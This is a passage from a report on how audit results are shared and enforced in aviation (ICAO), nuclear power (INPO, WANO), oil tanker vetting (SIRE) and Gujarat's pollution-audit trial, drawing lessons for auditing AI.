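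In 2007 the Assembly asked the Council to consider letting states see a little more of each other's security audit results. ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* describes the resulting arrangement, in which other governments can see two charts on a secure website. One shows how well the audited state has implemented the critical elements of security oversight, and the other shows how far it complies with ICAO's security standards. ICAO can also raise significant security concerns, with similar deadlines. It has 15 days to notify the state in writing, and the state then has at most 15 more to act. If the state fails to act, ICAO tells all other states that a concern exists, but not what it is.

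| Reader | Safety audit | Security audit |
|---|---|---|
| The audited state | Full report | Full report |
| Other governments | Full report, individual findings and any unresolved significant concern | Two charts, and the existence of any unresolved significant concern |
| The public | The state's score, and significant concerns still open after 90 days | Worldwide averages and common weaknesses |

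A government reading another state's safety audit can see what evidence the auditors reviewed and what progress ICAO has since confirmed. The audited state decides whether to release its plan for fixing an ordinary finding, but ICAO shows other governments the plan for fixing a significant concern.

After a security audit, a government may know that something is seriously wrong at airports its citizens use, but not whether the problem involves baggage, cargo or the perimeter fence. It can ask the audited state for the details, but it can't get them from ICAO. Withholding them from the public is clearly sensible. The case for withholding them from other governments is weaker because those governments have a legitimate use for the information, but sharing it among 193 member states would create a real risk of a leak.

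A state can still publicise a good result. In November 2025, The Nation's *ICAO audit shows strong improvement in Thailand's aviation security standards* (2025) reported "major progress" from an audit that had finished the day before. States with bad results have no reason to do the same, so the security audit results the public hears about are probably better than average.

### Did publication change what states did?

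ICAO credits the transparency of its safety audits with being "instrumental" in making aviation the safest form of transport. Its main evidence is a graph in which fatal accidents fall after 1999, while a projection has them rising with traffic. The projection assumes that, without the audits, the accident rate would have stayed at its lowest level of 1975–99, so any later improvement in aircraft or training also widens the gap between projected and actual accidents. ICAO acknowledges that technology and other safety efforts contributed, but the graph can't show how much of the fall was due to the audits, let alone to publishing their results.

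The scores are more direct evidence of the audits' effect, though not very encouraging. ICAO compared each state's latest audit with its previous one and counted 50 cases over ten years in which the score rose, by an average of 20.8 points, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of 15.3. The average change was a gain of about five points, which ICAO takes as a sign that the audits work. But in the audits of 2022–24, 25 scores rose by an average of 11.2 points and 17 fell by an average of 17.0, so the average change was slightly below zero.

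Some states have acted quickly on ICAO's findings. In December 2012, ICAO identified two significant safety concerns in India, about aircraft repairs and operators' permits. According to Bangalore Aviation (2013), India drew up a corrective action plan the next month, and by August ICAO had accepted the fixes and taken India off its list. India had strong reasons to hurry, some of which would have applied even if nobody else had known about the concerns. Thailand did not act in time. Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* reported that ICAO formalised its concern after the country's aviation department failed to deal adequately with problems from an earlier audit.

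The best evidence may be how long concerns stay open, since serious problems seem to last longer where the public never hears of them. At the end of 2024, nine safety concerns were open, and only one dated from before 2022. There were also 24 open security concerns, in 11 states that ICAO's public paper does not name. At least 14 of these dated from before 2022, because ICAO had identified only ten security concerns since the start of that year.

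Other explanations are possible. A state can resolve many safety concerns by suspending a dangerous procedure, but it can't suspend baggage screening, and getting new equipment and trained staff takes time. States also fixed 17 suspected security concerns before ICAO disclosed them to other governments. The prospect of disclosure may therefore be enough to prompt the easy fixes, while the harder ones need more pressure or money.

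### Do the scores reward paperwork?

A state can raise its score by producing documents, and a regulator with excellent files may pass even if its inspectors are lax. According to ICAO's *USOAP Update*, auditors mark a question satisfactory only if the state shows that it has implemented every part and supplies all the relevant evidence. A regulator with good inspectors can therefore fail because of bad filing.

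The trend in scores fits this objection. Between 2014 and 2024, the world averages for elements 1 to 5, which include laws, regulations and guidance, rose by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 3.7 for licensing, surveillance and resolving safety issues. In West and Central Africa, states satisfied 83% of the questions about aviation law in 2024, but only 36% of those about resolving safety issues.

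The gains can still be real. A state has to pass a law before it can enforce it, and the largest increase, 14.7 points, was in staff qualifications and training, which are more than paperwork. ICAO's methods may also skew the results. Improvements on paper probably raise the score sooner, because ICAO can confirm a new regulation from its headquarters in Montreal but usually has to send a team to confirm that inspectors are doing their jobs.

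Auditors do catch some gaps between rules and practice. In another of Singh's cases, a state required regular test flights to check its radio navigation aids, but nobody had calibrated the aids at two airports since 2019. The auditors could see this because the state had no recent inspections to show. If it had produced reports of careless inspections, they might have found nothing wrong, since ICAO's guidance for that audit question is to review procedures and verify reports.

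ICAO plans to consider judging some audit questions by outcomes while keeping its audits standardised. These aims partly conflict. Two audit teams will usually agree on whether a state has an inspection procedure, but they may disagree about whether its inspections make flying safer, which would make it easier for a government to dispute a bad public score.

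## Nuclear power: peer reviews kept within the industry

Nuclear operators in the United States avoid public arguments over their safety ratings by keeping the ratings private. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants reviews each station and rates it from 1 to 5. The company's chief executive learns the rating in a closed meeting, and people who live near the plant are never told.

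The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) runs the reviews. The industry founded it in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to an early account from the National Academies, the accident raised doubts about how companies selected, trained and evaluated plant operators. The industry incorporated INPO before the president's commission on the accident released its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*.

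The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 prompted operators in other countries to found a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo (WANO, 2019). INPO runs the Atlanta centre.

The companies that INPO reviews also run it, so it is not a third-party auditor. Their chief executives sit on its board, and their dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million a year. Every company with a licence to operate or build a commercial reactor in the United States is a member.

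### How a review works

The details come from INPO's own *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) and its chapter in *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in 2026.

INPO writes the criteria with the industry and sets them well above the legal minimum. An NRC inspector checks whether a plant complies with specific federal rules, while an INPO team assesses how close the plant comes to the best practice anywhere.

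A full review takes 18 to 25 people. Some work for INPO, many of them on loan from power companies for up to two years. Others join for a single review and do the same job at another company's plant as the people they are reviewing. INPO expected to borrow about 650 such peers for short assignments in 2025. These peers can recognize good maintenance, but they may hesitate to be harsh on people who could review them the next year.

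The team studies the plant's data beforehand and, if it can, watches a refuelling shutdown, when staff are busiest. On site, the reviewers observe people at work and put control-room crews through simulated emergencies. They assess technical subjects such as radiation protection, as well as the managers and the plant's safety culture, meaning whether people there put safety first. Since 2021, INPO has also made a lighter visit halfway between full reviews, with as few as four people for a strong plant and more for a weak one.

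The rating dates from a 1983 workshop where INPO gave chief executives indicators for their own plants, including a judgement of overall performance. The board then decided that INPO should share such a judgement privately after every review. A rating of 1 means excellent, and a 5 means that the "margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced".

At the exit meeting, the team also gives the chief executive subjective comments, often based on intuition, about problems that have not yet affected the plant's performance. INPO has kept some of these comments out of the written report. A reviewer who suspects that a plant manager is afraid of the union can say so at the meeting, but might not if the remark would be published.

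The company responds to each shortfall with specific corrective actions. INPO records these in the final report, and later teams check whether they worked. Between visits, INPO monitors operating data and sends each American plant a summary twice a quarter. Plants whose performance is declining get more visits and help from experts at other companies.

### The pressure behind the rating

INPO's members may not pass its reports to outsiders or use them for commercial advantage, and they try to keep INPO out of lawsuits. INPO also doesn't share the details of a plant's review with other members, and has no equivalent of IOSA's consent rule. Members can, however, compare their operating data with other stations', and their staff see inside other plants when they serve on review teams.

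Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, explains why competitors would accept peer reviews. After Three Mile Island, operators saw that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each company had a stake in how the worst one ran its reactors. The blogger Jack Devanney adds that the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, gave operators a financial reason too, because it in effect made them each other's insurers.

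The rating also affects what companies pay for insurance, because members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's collective insurer, have told INPO to share their reports with NEIL. INPO can suspend a member that ignores it. It had never done so by 2007, but it warned that a suspended company would have trouble getting insurance.

The regulator, the NRC, has a limited role in these reviews. Its staff may watch some of them if the plant agrees, and INPO has encouraged plants to let the NRC read their results on site. When INPO finds a breach that the law requires the company to report, it tells the company first but must make sure the NRC learns of it.

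### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a good test of private pressure because a confidential INPO letter about it ended up in the NRC's files. Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote the letter to the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, in January 1988. The company's president then forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO had seen trouble as early as December 1984, when its reviewers found declining performance and managers who were unwilling to confront poor work, and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low" and found the company's managers defensive at the exit meeting. In March 1986 the plant's operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction, and Pate met privately with the top two executives. INPO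 reviewed the plant ahead of schedule again that October, saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

On 24 March 1987 the NRC was told that operators were sleeping in the control room, and a week later it ordered the plant to shut down. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that the sleeping had gone on for at least five months, so it had begun by about the time INPO raised the rating.

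Six engineers from General Electric had reported the operators. The company had hired them in late 1986, one for each shift, to make the control room more professional. They told its managers first, without result, and then went to the NRC. People the company later interviewed described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

INPO was right about the plant's managers more than two years before the shutdown, but it couldn't make them change, and the insurer, NEIL, doesn't seem to have done so either. NEIL had required Philadelphia Electric to have INPO send it every report from November 1984, so it should have known about the rating of 5. Pate's 31-point chronology mentions nothing that NEIL did in response, which is discouraging for anyone who wants insurers to enforce audits of AI. NEIL may have raised the premium, but if so, the increase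 wasn't enough to make the managers change.

Public pressure hadn't worked either. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for operators' errors and complained of their complacency, but the misconduct continued until insiders reported it to an authority that could close the plant. Peach Bottom is therefore weak evidence that publishing INPO's ratings would have helped.

INPO became more forceful after the shutdown. It rated the plant 5 again in September 1987. When its team presented its findings that October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about problems when the company had just reorganised. Pate's letter in January called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed corporate management. He asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Letting more people read its criticism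 was INPO's strongest remaining measure.

Austin sent it to the NRC on 29 January, saying it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned on 3 February, after the criticism had become public, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. The timing suggests publicity mattered, but the whole board had received the letter three weeks earlier and might have forced him out anyway. The reactors stayed shut until May and December 1989, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

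### Can the public demand the reports?

Some INPO reports reach the NRC, and Americans can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for a set of INPO reports. These covered events at plants, drew on candid comments from employees, and were not reviews with ratings. INPO had supplied them voluntarily, on condition that the NRC would not pass them on without INPO's consent. The NRC refused the request under Exemption 4 of the Act, which covers confidential commercial information.

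Under *National Parks*, a 1974 precedent, such information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get similar information in future or substantially harm the provider's competitive position. A trial judge ruled for the NRC, but in 1987 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that ruling in an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The NRC could force its licensees to hand over the reports, so the panel wanted evidence that compelled reports would be worse.

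The trial judge ruled for the NRC a second time, and in 1991 a second panel sent the case back for testimony from ordinary plant workers about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO. Their testimony would have been direct evidence on the candour argument. But the full court set the panel's ruling aside and reheard the case itself, so that inquiry never took place.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the full court ruled seven to four for the NRC. Judge Buckley's majority opinion kept the *National Parks* test, which seven other appeals courts had adopted, but only for information that the government requires people to provide. Information that people provide voluntarily would be confidential if they would not customarily release it to the public. Buckley relied on the exemption's two purposes, encouraging people to provide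 information voluntarily and protecting those who are required to provide it. He also thought a categorical rule would be easier to apply.

Ginsburg dissented, joined by three colleagues. Her 1987 opinion had required the agency to show both that the provider customarily kept the information private and that disclosure would harm an interest Congress meant to protect. The majority dropped the second requirement for voluntary submissions, so the provider's own practice would decide the matter and no court would ask whether secrecy served a purpose. The rule also gave agencies a way to avoid disclosure, because an agency that could demand a report might instead accept it as a voluntary submission and keep it from the public.

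In 2019 the Supreme Court went further in a case about food-stamp spending at individual grocery shops. It held that commercial information is confidential "at least where" its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy, according to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The six-justice majority rejected the framework of *National Parks* and *Critical Mass* altogether, according to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020).

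For INPO the outcome is much the same, because it keeps its reports private and the NRC has promised to do the same. The change matters more for information that companies must hand over. An agency can now require a commercially sensitive audit report, promise to keep it private, and refuse a public request for it without showing that disclosure would cause competitive harm. The words "at least where" leave open whether the agency needs to make the promise.

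### Did the reviews make plants safer?

American plants have improved greatly since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. According to the NRC volume, performance was at record highs at the end of 2024, although emergency shutdowns had increased in late 2023 and early 2024.

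These figures come from INPO, and output is an imperfect measure of safety. A plant whose managers put off repairs can run for a while with as few interruptions as a well-run plant.

It is also hard to tell what caused the improvement. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, whereas aviation has at least a flawed comparison group in the airlines outside IOSA. The government also changed its approach. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) attributes safety gains to the end of the favourable treatment that politicians and regulators had once given the industry. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Such a model has to separate INPO's influence from the NRC's, although both were putting pressure on the same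 plants at the same time.

Improvement after an INPO campaign on a single problem does not prove that the campaign worked, because INPO starts a campaign when a problem is unusually bad, and some bad runs end without help. For example, failures of main generators doubled between 1999 and 2003, INPO began special visits in 2004, and by 2007 it reported that the trend had stabilised.

### Weak plants and what outsiders can know

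A resident near a plant rated 4 has no way to learn its rating. The NRC publishes its own assessments, but they barely distinguish between plants. For 2025, the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

Outsiders also can't check whether INPO's ratings are accurate. INPO wrote in September 2007 that it had not given any station a 5, the lowest rating, for over a decade. That period includes 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO called this a "defining moment" for the industry and blamed it partly on poor safety culture, which its teams are supposed to assess. Because INPO doesn't publish its reports, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers missed the weakness or saw it and didn't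 think it deserved a 5.

The mutual dependence that Rees describes gives operators a strong reason to criticize a weak plant harshly in private and an equally strong reason not to expose it, because a public scandal at one plant hurts them all. I think this makes the system better at pressing managers who are willing to listen than at dealing with those who aren't.

The government still relies on the system. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has defended plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But membership is voluntary, and only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. An accident at any of the other eight could still harm the companies that did join.

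### WANO before and after Fukushima

WANO adopted the same confidential method and carried out its first review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. In the 2000s, WANO reviewed American plants about every six years, and INPO conducted its own reviews in between. Reviewers were already visiting plants in several countries when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011.

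WANO's later reforms suggest what had been missing. A commission it set up in April 2011 led to 12 projects. In *Safety seven years on*, Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, said one lesson was that WANO had to help limit the damage from accidents as well as prevent them. WANO added operators' emergency plans to its reviews and, as it explains in *Peer review*, moved towards a full review every four years with a follow-up after two.

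Two other changes brought WANO closer to INPO. It now requires a review of each company's headquarters every six years and gives each plant a confidential numerical rating (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). It also began reviewing its own regional centres in 2012, starting with Atlanta (WANO, 2015).

Outsiders rarely learn what a review found. One exception is the Ohi plant in Japan, which WANO described in *Peer Review*, an article promoting the programme. A 2015 review found that managers there had worked so hard on the new post-Fukushima rules that they had let safety during reactor shutdowns slip, and they made changes. This is probably a flattering example, like the security audits that states choose to publicise.

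## Oil tankers: inspection reports shared through a common database

Unlike nuclear operators, who review one another's plants, oil companies inspect their suppliers. An oil company often hires a tanker from an independent owner to carry its cargo. If the ship breaks up, the company's oil can wash ashore and the company can be named in the news, even though it doesn't own the ship. *SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers*, by Grbić, Čulin and Perković, explains that oil and chemical companies began checking ships before hiring them to limit their liability and protect their reputations. This checking, called vetting, covers the owner, the ship's history and its record in port inspections, and usually includes a visit by an inspector.

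The Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF), an association with 111 members, was founded in 1970, three years after the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall. In 1993 it launched the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE). A company that inspects a tanker submits its report to a database, where other approved companies can buy it. According to OCIMF's *Annual Report 2026* (2026), inspectors carried out 24,447 inspections of 10,039 ships in 2025, and companies bought 181,523 reports, about seven for every inspection.

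In ISO's terms, a SIRE inspection is second-party because the inspector works for a customer. It is also narrower than an audit. OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0*, the programme's official guide, calls it "an inspection and not an audit", since inspectors examine the ship and how its crew work, not the whole company. But the reports are shared among approved readers much as IOSA reports are, and in SIRE those readers order the inspections.

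### From request to report

Under OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0 Conditions of Participation, Policies and Procedures* (2023), only a ship's operator can request an inspection. The operator is the company that runs the ship, and it may or may not own it. It names one or more oil companies in order of preference. If the first declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the request passes to the next. An oil company that wants a particular ship inspected tells the operator to submit a request naming only that company.

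The operator therefore has some say in which company orders the inspection, but the oil company chooses the inspector. Software checks each candidate. The oil company should not send anyone with a conflict of interest involving the ship or its operator. It should also avoid anyone who inspected the same ship in the past year, or who did more than a quarter of their inspections that year on the operator's ships.

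OCIMF's member companies nominate inspectors, and OCIMF accredits them. In 2018, candidates took a four-day course, passed a written exam and then carried out an inspection while an auditor assessed them. Accreditation lasted three years at a time. In 2025 there were 483 ship inspectors, who averaged about 51 inspections each. Stashower (2014), a former tanker captain who became an inspector, did 80 to 90 a year and spent eight to ten hours on board each time.

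OCIMF, citing competition law, leaves the oil company and the operator to decide who pays for an inspection. In practice, the shipowner has tended to pay. In a 2013 press release, published by The Maritime Executive as *Is the $300M Tanker Vetting Industry Out of Control?*, the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO put the average cost at about $5,000 and complained that inspectors' travel could cost almost as much again. INTERTANKO's total of $300 million a year looks doubtful. It would pay for 60,000 inspections at $5,000 each, more than twice as many as SIRE recorded even in 2025, so it must include a lot of other costs or be too high. The customer chooses the inspector even when the owner pays, and experiments on auditor pay, which the next section covers, suggest that this separation matters.

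At the end of the visit, the inspector goes through every "negative observation" (SIRE's term for a finding) with the captain. The captain can offer more evidence, and the inspector may change the observation. If the captain stops a visit that is going badly, the inspector must still submit the part already completed.

The inspector has 72 hours to submit the answers. The oil company then checks them for mistakes, but it can't edit them and has to ask the inspector to make any corrections. Once the company releases the draft, the operator has 14 days to comment before the report enters the database automatically. The operator can add further comments later but can't delete the earlier ones.

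SIRE has no equivalent of IOSA's rule that an airline must close its findings. An operator can write that it has replaced a faulty valve, and the inspector doesn't have to check. The next inspector sees earlier negative observations on the most important questions, but that inspection could be months later.

An operator with a bad report has reason to want a better one quickly, so OCIMF requires an explanation for any inspection within 30 days of the last. It can also withdraw a "covering inspection", such as one carried out before the operator has had time to fix the underlying problems from the previous visit. Nobody may withdraw a report just because the operator dislikes it.

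### Who reads the reports

OCIMF sells the reports to its members, terminal operators, port and canal authorities, and other companies that regularly charter tankers. Members pay £47 per report and other buyers pay £58, a tiny fraction of the cost of an inspection. Government bodies responsible for ship safety or pollution get the reports free. Each report stays on sale for 12 months and in the database for two years.

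Unlike an airline under IOSA, a tanker operator doesn't approve each reader of its reports. It also can't show a good report to anyone outside the company, because OCIMF limits operators to internal use. Buyers may not pass reports on either. People living on the coasts a tanker passes have no access to the reports.

Repeat inspections continue even though reports are cheap. INTERTANKO complained in 2013 that charterers, the companies that hire ships, insisted on their own inspections when the database already held valid reports. It wanted one inspection per ship every six months. In 2025 the average was 2.4 per ship, so at least 4,369 inspections exceeded the two a year that INTERTANKO wanted for each ship. In OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0 Programme Survey 2024/25*, only 37% of respondents from the companies that order inspections agreed that the programme reduced repeats, and 26% disagreed.

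The same survey suggests why a company might not trust another's report. Among respondents from companies that order inspections, 62% agreed that SIRE reports describe ships' safety accurately, compared with 82% of those who only read the reports. However, the percentages imply that only 17 such readers answered. OCIMF has since set up a working group on the companies that submit reports, in response to members' concerns about quality.

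### Why there is no pass mark

A SIRE inspection report lists observations about a tanker but does not pass or fail it. Each charterer applies its own standards to those observations, so one company may hire a ship that another rejects after reading the same report.

One good reason for this is that a faulty mooring winch matters more to a company loading at an exposed offshore terminal than to one using a sheltered dock. Competition law is probably another reason. OCIMF's members compete with one another and are also the shipowners' customers, so a joint list of unacceptable ships could look like a boycott. OCIMF has filed its rules on who may receive reports with the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission.

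The lack of a verdict also means that nobody vouches for the ship. OCIMF's *Port State Registration Information*, which sets out the programme's terms as of 2000, disclaims responsibility for the choice of inspectors, the inspections and the content of the reports. The company that orders an inspection now warrants that, to the best of its knowledge, the report contains no errors by the inspector, but it does not warrant that the ship is safe. The charterer has to decide for itself, so it needs staff who can interpret a long technical report.

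A shipowner can legally refuse to take part, but, as Stashower pointed out, an oil company doesn't have to hire the ship. According to *SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers*, many charter contracts contain vetting clauses. The inspection reports can therefore determine whether a ship gets work, even though the programme issues no verdicts.

### SIRE 2.0

OCIMF replaced its old questionnaire with SIRE 2.0 on 2 September 2024. According to a 2026 article in Naftika Chronika, the old questionnaire concentrated on equipment and documents and did too little to assess how crews applied procedures or why they made mistakes.

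Software now compiles a different set of questions for each inspection, of four types:

- **Core questions** deal with the most serious risks and come up at every inspection of a ship to which they apply.
- **Rotational questions** come up occasionally, and the crew can't predict which ones they will get.
- **Conditional questions** check something the operator has declared, such as a specialist audit that it says it carried out.
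- **Campaign questions** go to every ship for a fixed period. In October 2025, after attacks on shipping, OCIMF added questions on how crews protect a ship against boarders.

OCIMF publishes its whole library of questions, so crews can prepare for any of them, but preparing for only a few is risky. OCIMF ignores a ship's past results when it selects the questions, so a tanker that did badly on navigation in its last inspection gets no extra navigation questions. IATA, by contrast, adjusts its renewal audits to each airline. OCIMF also doesn't look for patterns across a company's fleet, leaving that to readers who buy enough reports.

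The largest change is in how inspectors record human performance. If an inspector asks an officer to show how to launch a lifeboat and the officer does two steps in the wrong order, the inspector records that the performance fell below expectations and selects a likely influence from a fixed list. These "performance influencing factors" include fatigue, workload and confusing equipment. Inspectors can also record when an officer does unusually well, which they cannot do for equipment or procedures.

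This should give a charterer more information than a ticked box would, but it is difficult for an inspector who has known the crew for only a few hours. Nervousness during the inspection can affect performance, and OCIMF tells inspectors to record it when they see it. Crew members may also be less open if they think a comment could be traced to them, which is easy when, for example, the ship has only one chief engineer.

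OCIMF also monitors the inspectors. Their tablets record when they made each observation, the ship's position and how many steps they took. OCIMF could use this data to detect an inspector who claimed to have examined a whole tanker but never left the captain's office.

Early results are hard to interpret. AJOT's *First SIRE 2.0 inspections point to significant challenges for tanker crews* reported that the training company WiseStella had counted 204 low-scoring areas in 26 inspections, 75 of them (37%) related to human factors. Maritime Trainer's *SIRE 2.0 Analysis* gives the same share from INTERTANKO's much larger set of 7,241 inspections. WiseStella and Maritime Trainer both sell training, so they benefit if operators worry about their crews. INTERTANKO's figures also show the average number of negative observations falling from 6.33 per inspection, which may be because ships have become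 safer or because crews have got used to the new questions. OCIMF advises readers to consider the nature of the observations rather than their number.

### Port inspectors and classification societies

Two other sets of inspectors examine tankers. Governments inspect foreign ships that visit their ports, a practice called port state control, and can detain a ship until its operator has made it safe to sail. The Paris MoU (2026), a group of maritime authorities in Europe and the North Atlantic, carries out an average of some 16,000 inspections a year, covering all kinds of ships. It publishes the results and sorts the countries where ships are registered into white, grey and black lists according to how often their ships are detained.

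Public inspectors also make follow-up visits. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *2025 Inspections Report* (2026) lists 2,768 initial inspections of foreign ships and 1,848 follow-ups. SIRE's questions about running a tanker are more detailed, but SIRE has no power to hold a ship in port and does not include follow-up visits.

Classification societies are private bodies that write technical rules for building and maintaining ships and survey ships against those rules. A ship needs their certificates to get insurance and work, and many governments also rely on them for the safety certificates that international law requires. Their customers are shipowners, who can switch societies if they find one too strict.

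| | SIRE | Port state control | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspecting body | Oil company, from those the operator names | The port's government | Shipowner |
| Who usually pays | Shipowner | Mostly the government | Shipowner |
| Result | Observations without a verdict | List of deficiencies, and detention if they are serious | Certificate |
| Who can see the details | Approved readers | Anyone | The owner and the ship's country of registration |

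### The Erika

The tanker Erika had valid certificates when it broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999. It was 24 years old, sailed under the Maltese flag and was carrying heavy fuel oil for the French company Total. About 20,000 tonnes spilled. French investigators traced the break-up to corrosion that had weakened the hull.

In 1998, the owner had moved the ship from the classification society Bureau Veritas to an Italian one, RINA, which surveyed the ship and renewed its certificates. French courts later convicted RINA of negligence, along with the owner, the manager and Total, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

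Shipowners' payments to classification societies can't fully explain why the safeguards failed, because Total also accepted the Erika, even though it had every reason to avoid a spill. A vetting inspector who spends a day on a working tanker can't examine the steel inside all its tanks. Vetting therefore depends on the classification survey to check that steel, which is what failed on the Erika. Under SIRE 2.0, charterers can also see data on the operator's own inspections of its cargo and ballast tanks, as OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0 Inspection Report Format and Transition Report Anonymisation Process* illustrates. These data help only if the operator is honest and its inspections are good.

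The case against Total also bears on who is responsible when an inspection report has no verdict. No law required Total to vet ships, but the courts held that it had been careless in applying a procedure it had adopted voluntarily. Leaving the charterer to decide whether to hire a ship can therefore make it legally responsible. The ruling could also give a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against vetting at all.

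### Does vetting prevent accidents?

The most useful study, a 2011 paper by Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij, estimated how much an inspection reduced a ship's risk of total loss and put a monetary value on the reduction. It used data on more than half a million ship arrivals from 2002 to 2007, along with port inspections in the United States and Australia and inspections from three private vetting schemes. Port inspections and private vetting both produced savings, and private vetting produced more, especially for tankers.

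This is better evidence than IATA's comparison of accident rates, but it has the same problem, which a statistical model can only partly adjust for. Owners who seek work from oil companies probably maintain their ships better anyway. Total losses are also a narrow measure, since a tanker can cause a serious spill without being lost. The data long predate SIRE 2.0, so they can't show whether its questions about human performance help.

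Like IATA, OCIMF has the records to test whether worse reports predict accidents, but it says that it analyses anonymised inspection data for internal use only. Even a strong link would not show what happens to the ships that oil companies reject. They may be scrapped, or less careful charterers may hire them to carry oil on the same routes.

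## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

A tanker's customer chooses the inspector, even when the shipowner pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial that tested whether auditors are more honest when the company being audited doesn't choose them. Some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat continued to hire their own pollution auditors, while others were assigned one at random.

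### The Gujarat trial

The old arrangement dated from 1996, when the state's High Court ordered yearly audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory in the trial's category hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit in three seasons of the year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

On paper, this scheme had safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and required them to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing a false report. Audit prices suggest that these safeguards didn't work. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, about $480. The researchers estimated that auditing a typical textile plant actually cost roughly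 40,000 rupees, which means that many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

The trial covered all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. A random draw put 233 of them in the treatment group, and the other 240 carried on as before. The treatment had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
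2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. That covered the work and left a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning the factory, typically about ten days after the audit. The colleges held a different class of certificate and never competed for these factories' business.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

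Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of control factories, whose auditors did not expect these checks. The control auditors had reported 7% of factories over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors most often reported readings just under the limit, which make a factory look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

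| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Control factories | Treatment factories |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The treatment cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Several audit firms worked for both groups at once and reported more truthfully at the treatment factories, so the improvement didn't come from attracting better firms.

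The treatment factories also became cleaner, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and most came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of usually keeping its harshest measures, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations, so factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. A few very dirty control factories account for part of the effect, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

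The trial can't show how much each part of the package contributed, because every treatment factory got all of it. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and some would probably fail alone. For example, a factory that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, however well the pool pays. The bonuses may have mattered, because the pollution that treatment auditors reported jumped when the bonuses began, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the people doing the repeat measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

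In both groups of the trial, the reports went only to the factory and the regulator, so the auditors became more honest without their reports being published. The scheme did need a regulator with the power to punish and a quantity that a second team could remeasure.

### PIP: nobody tested the product

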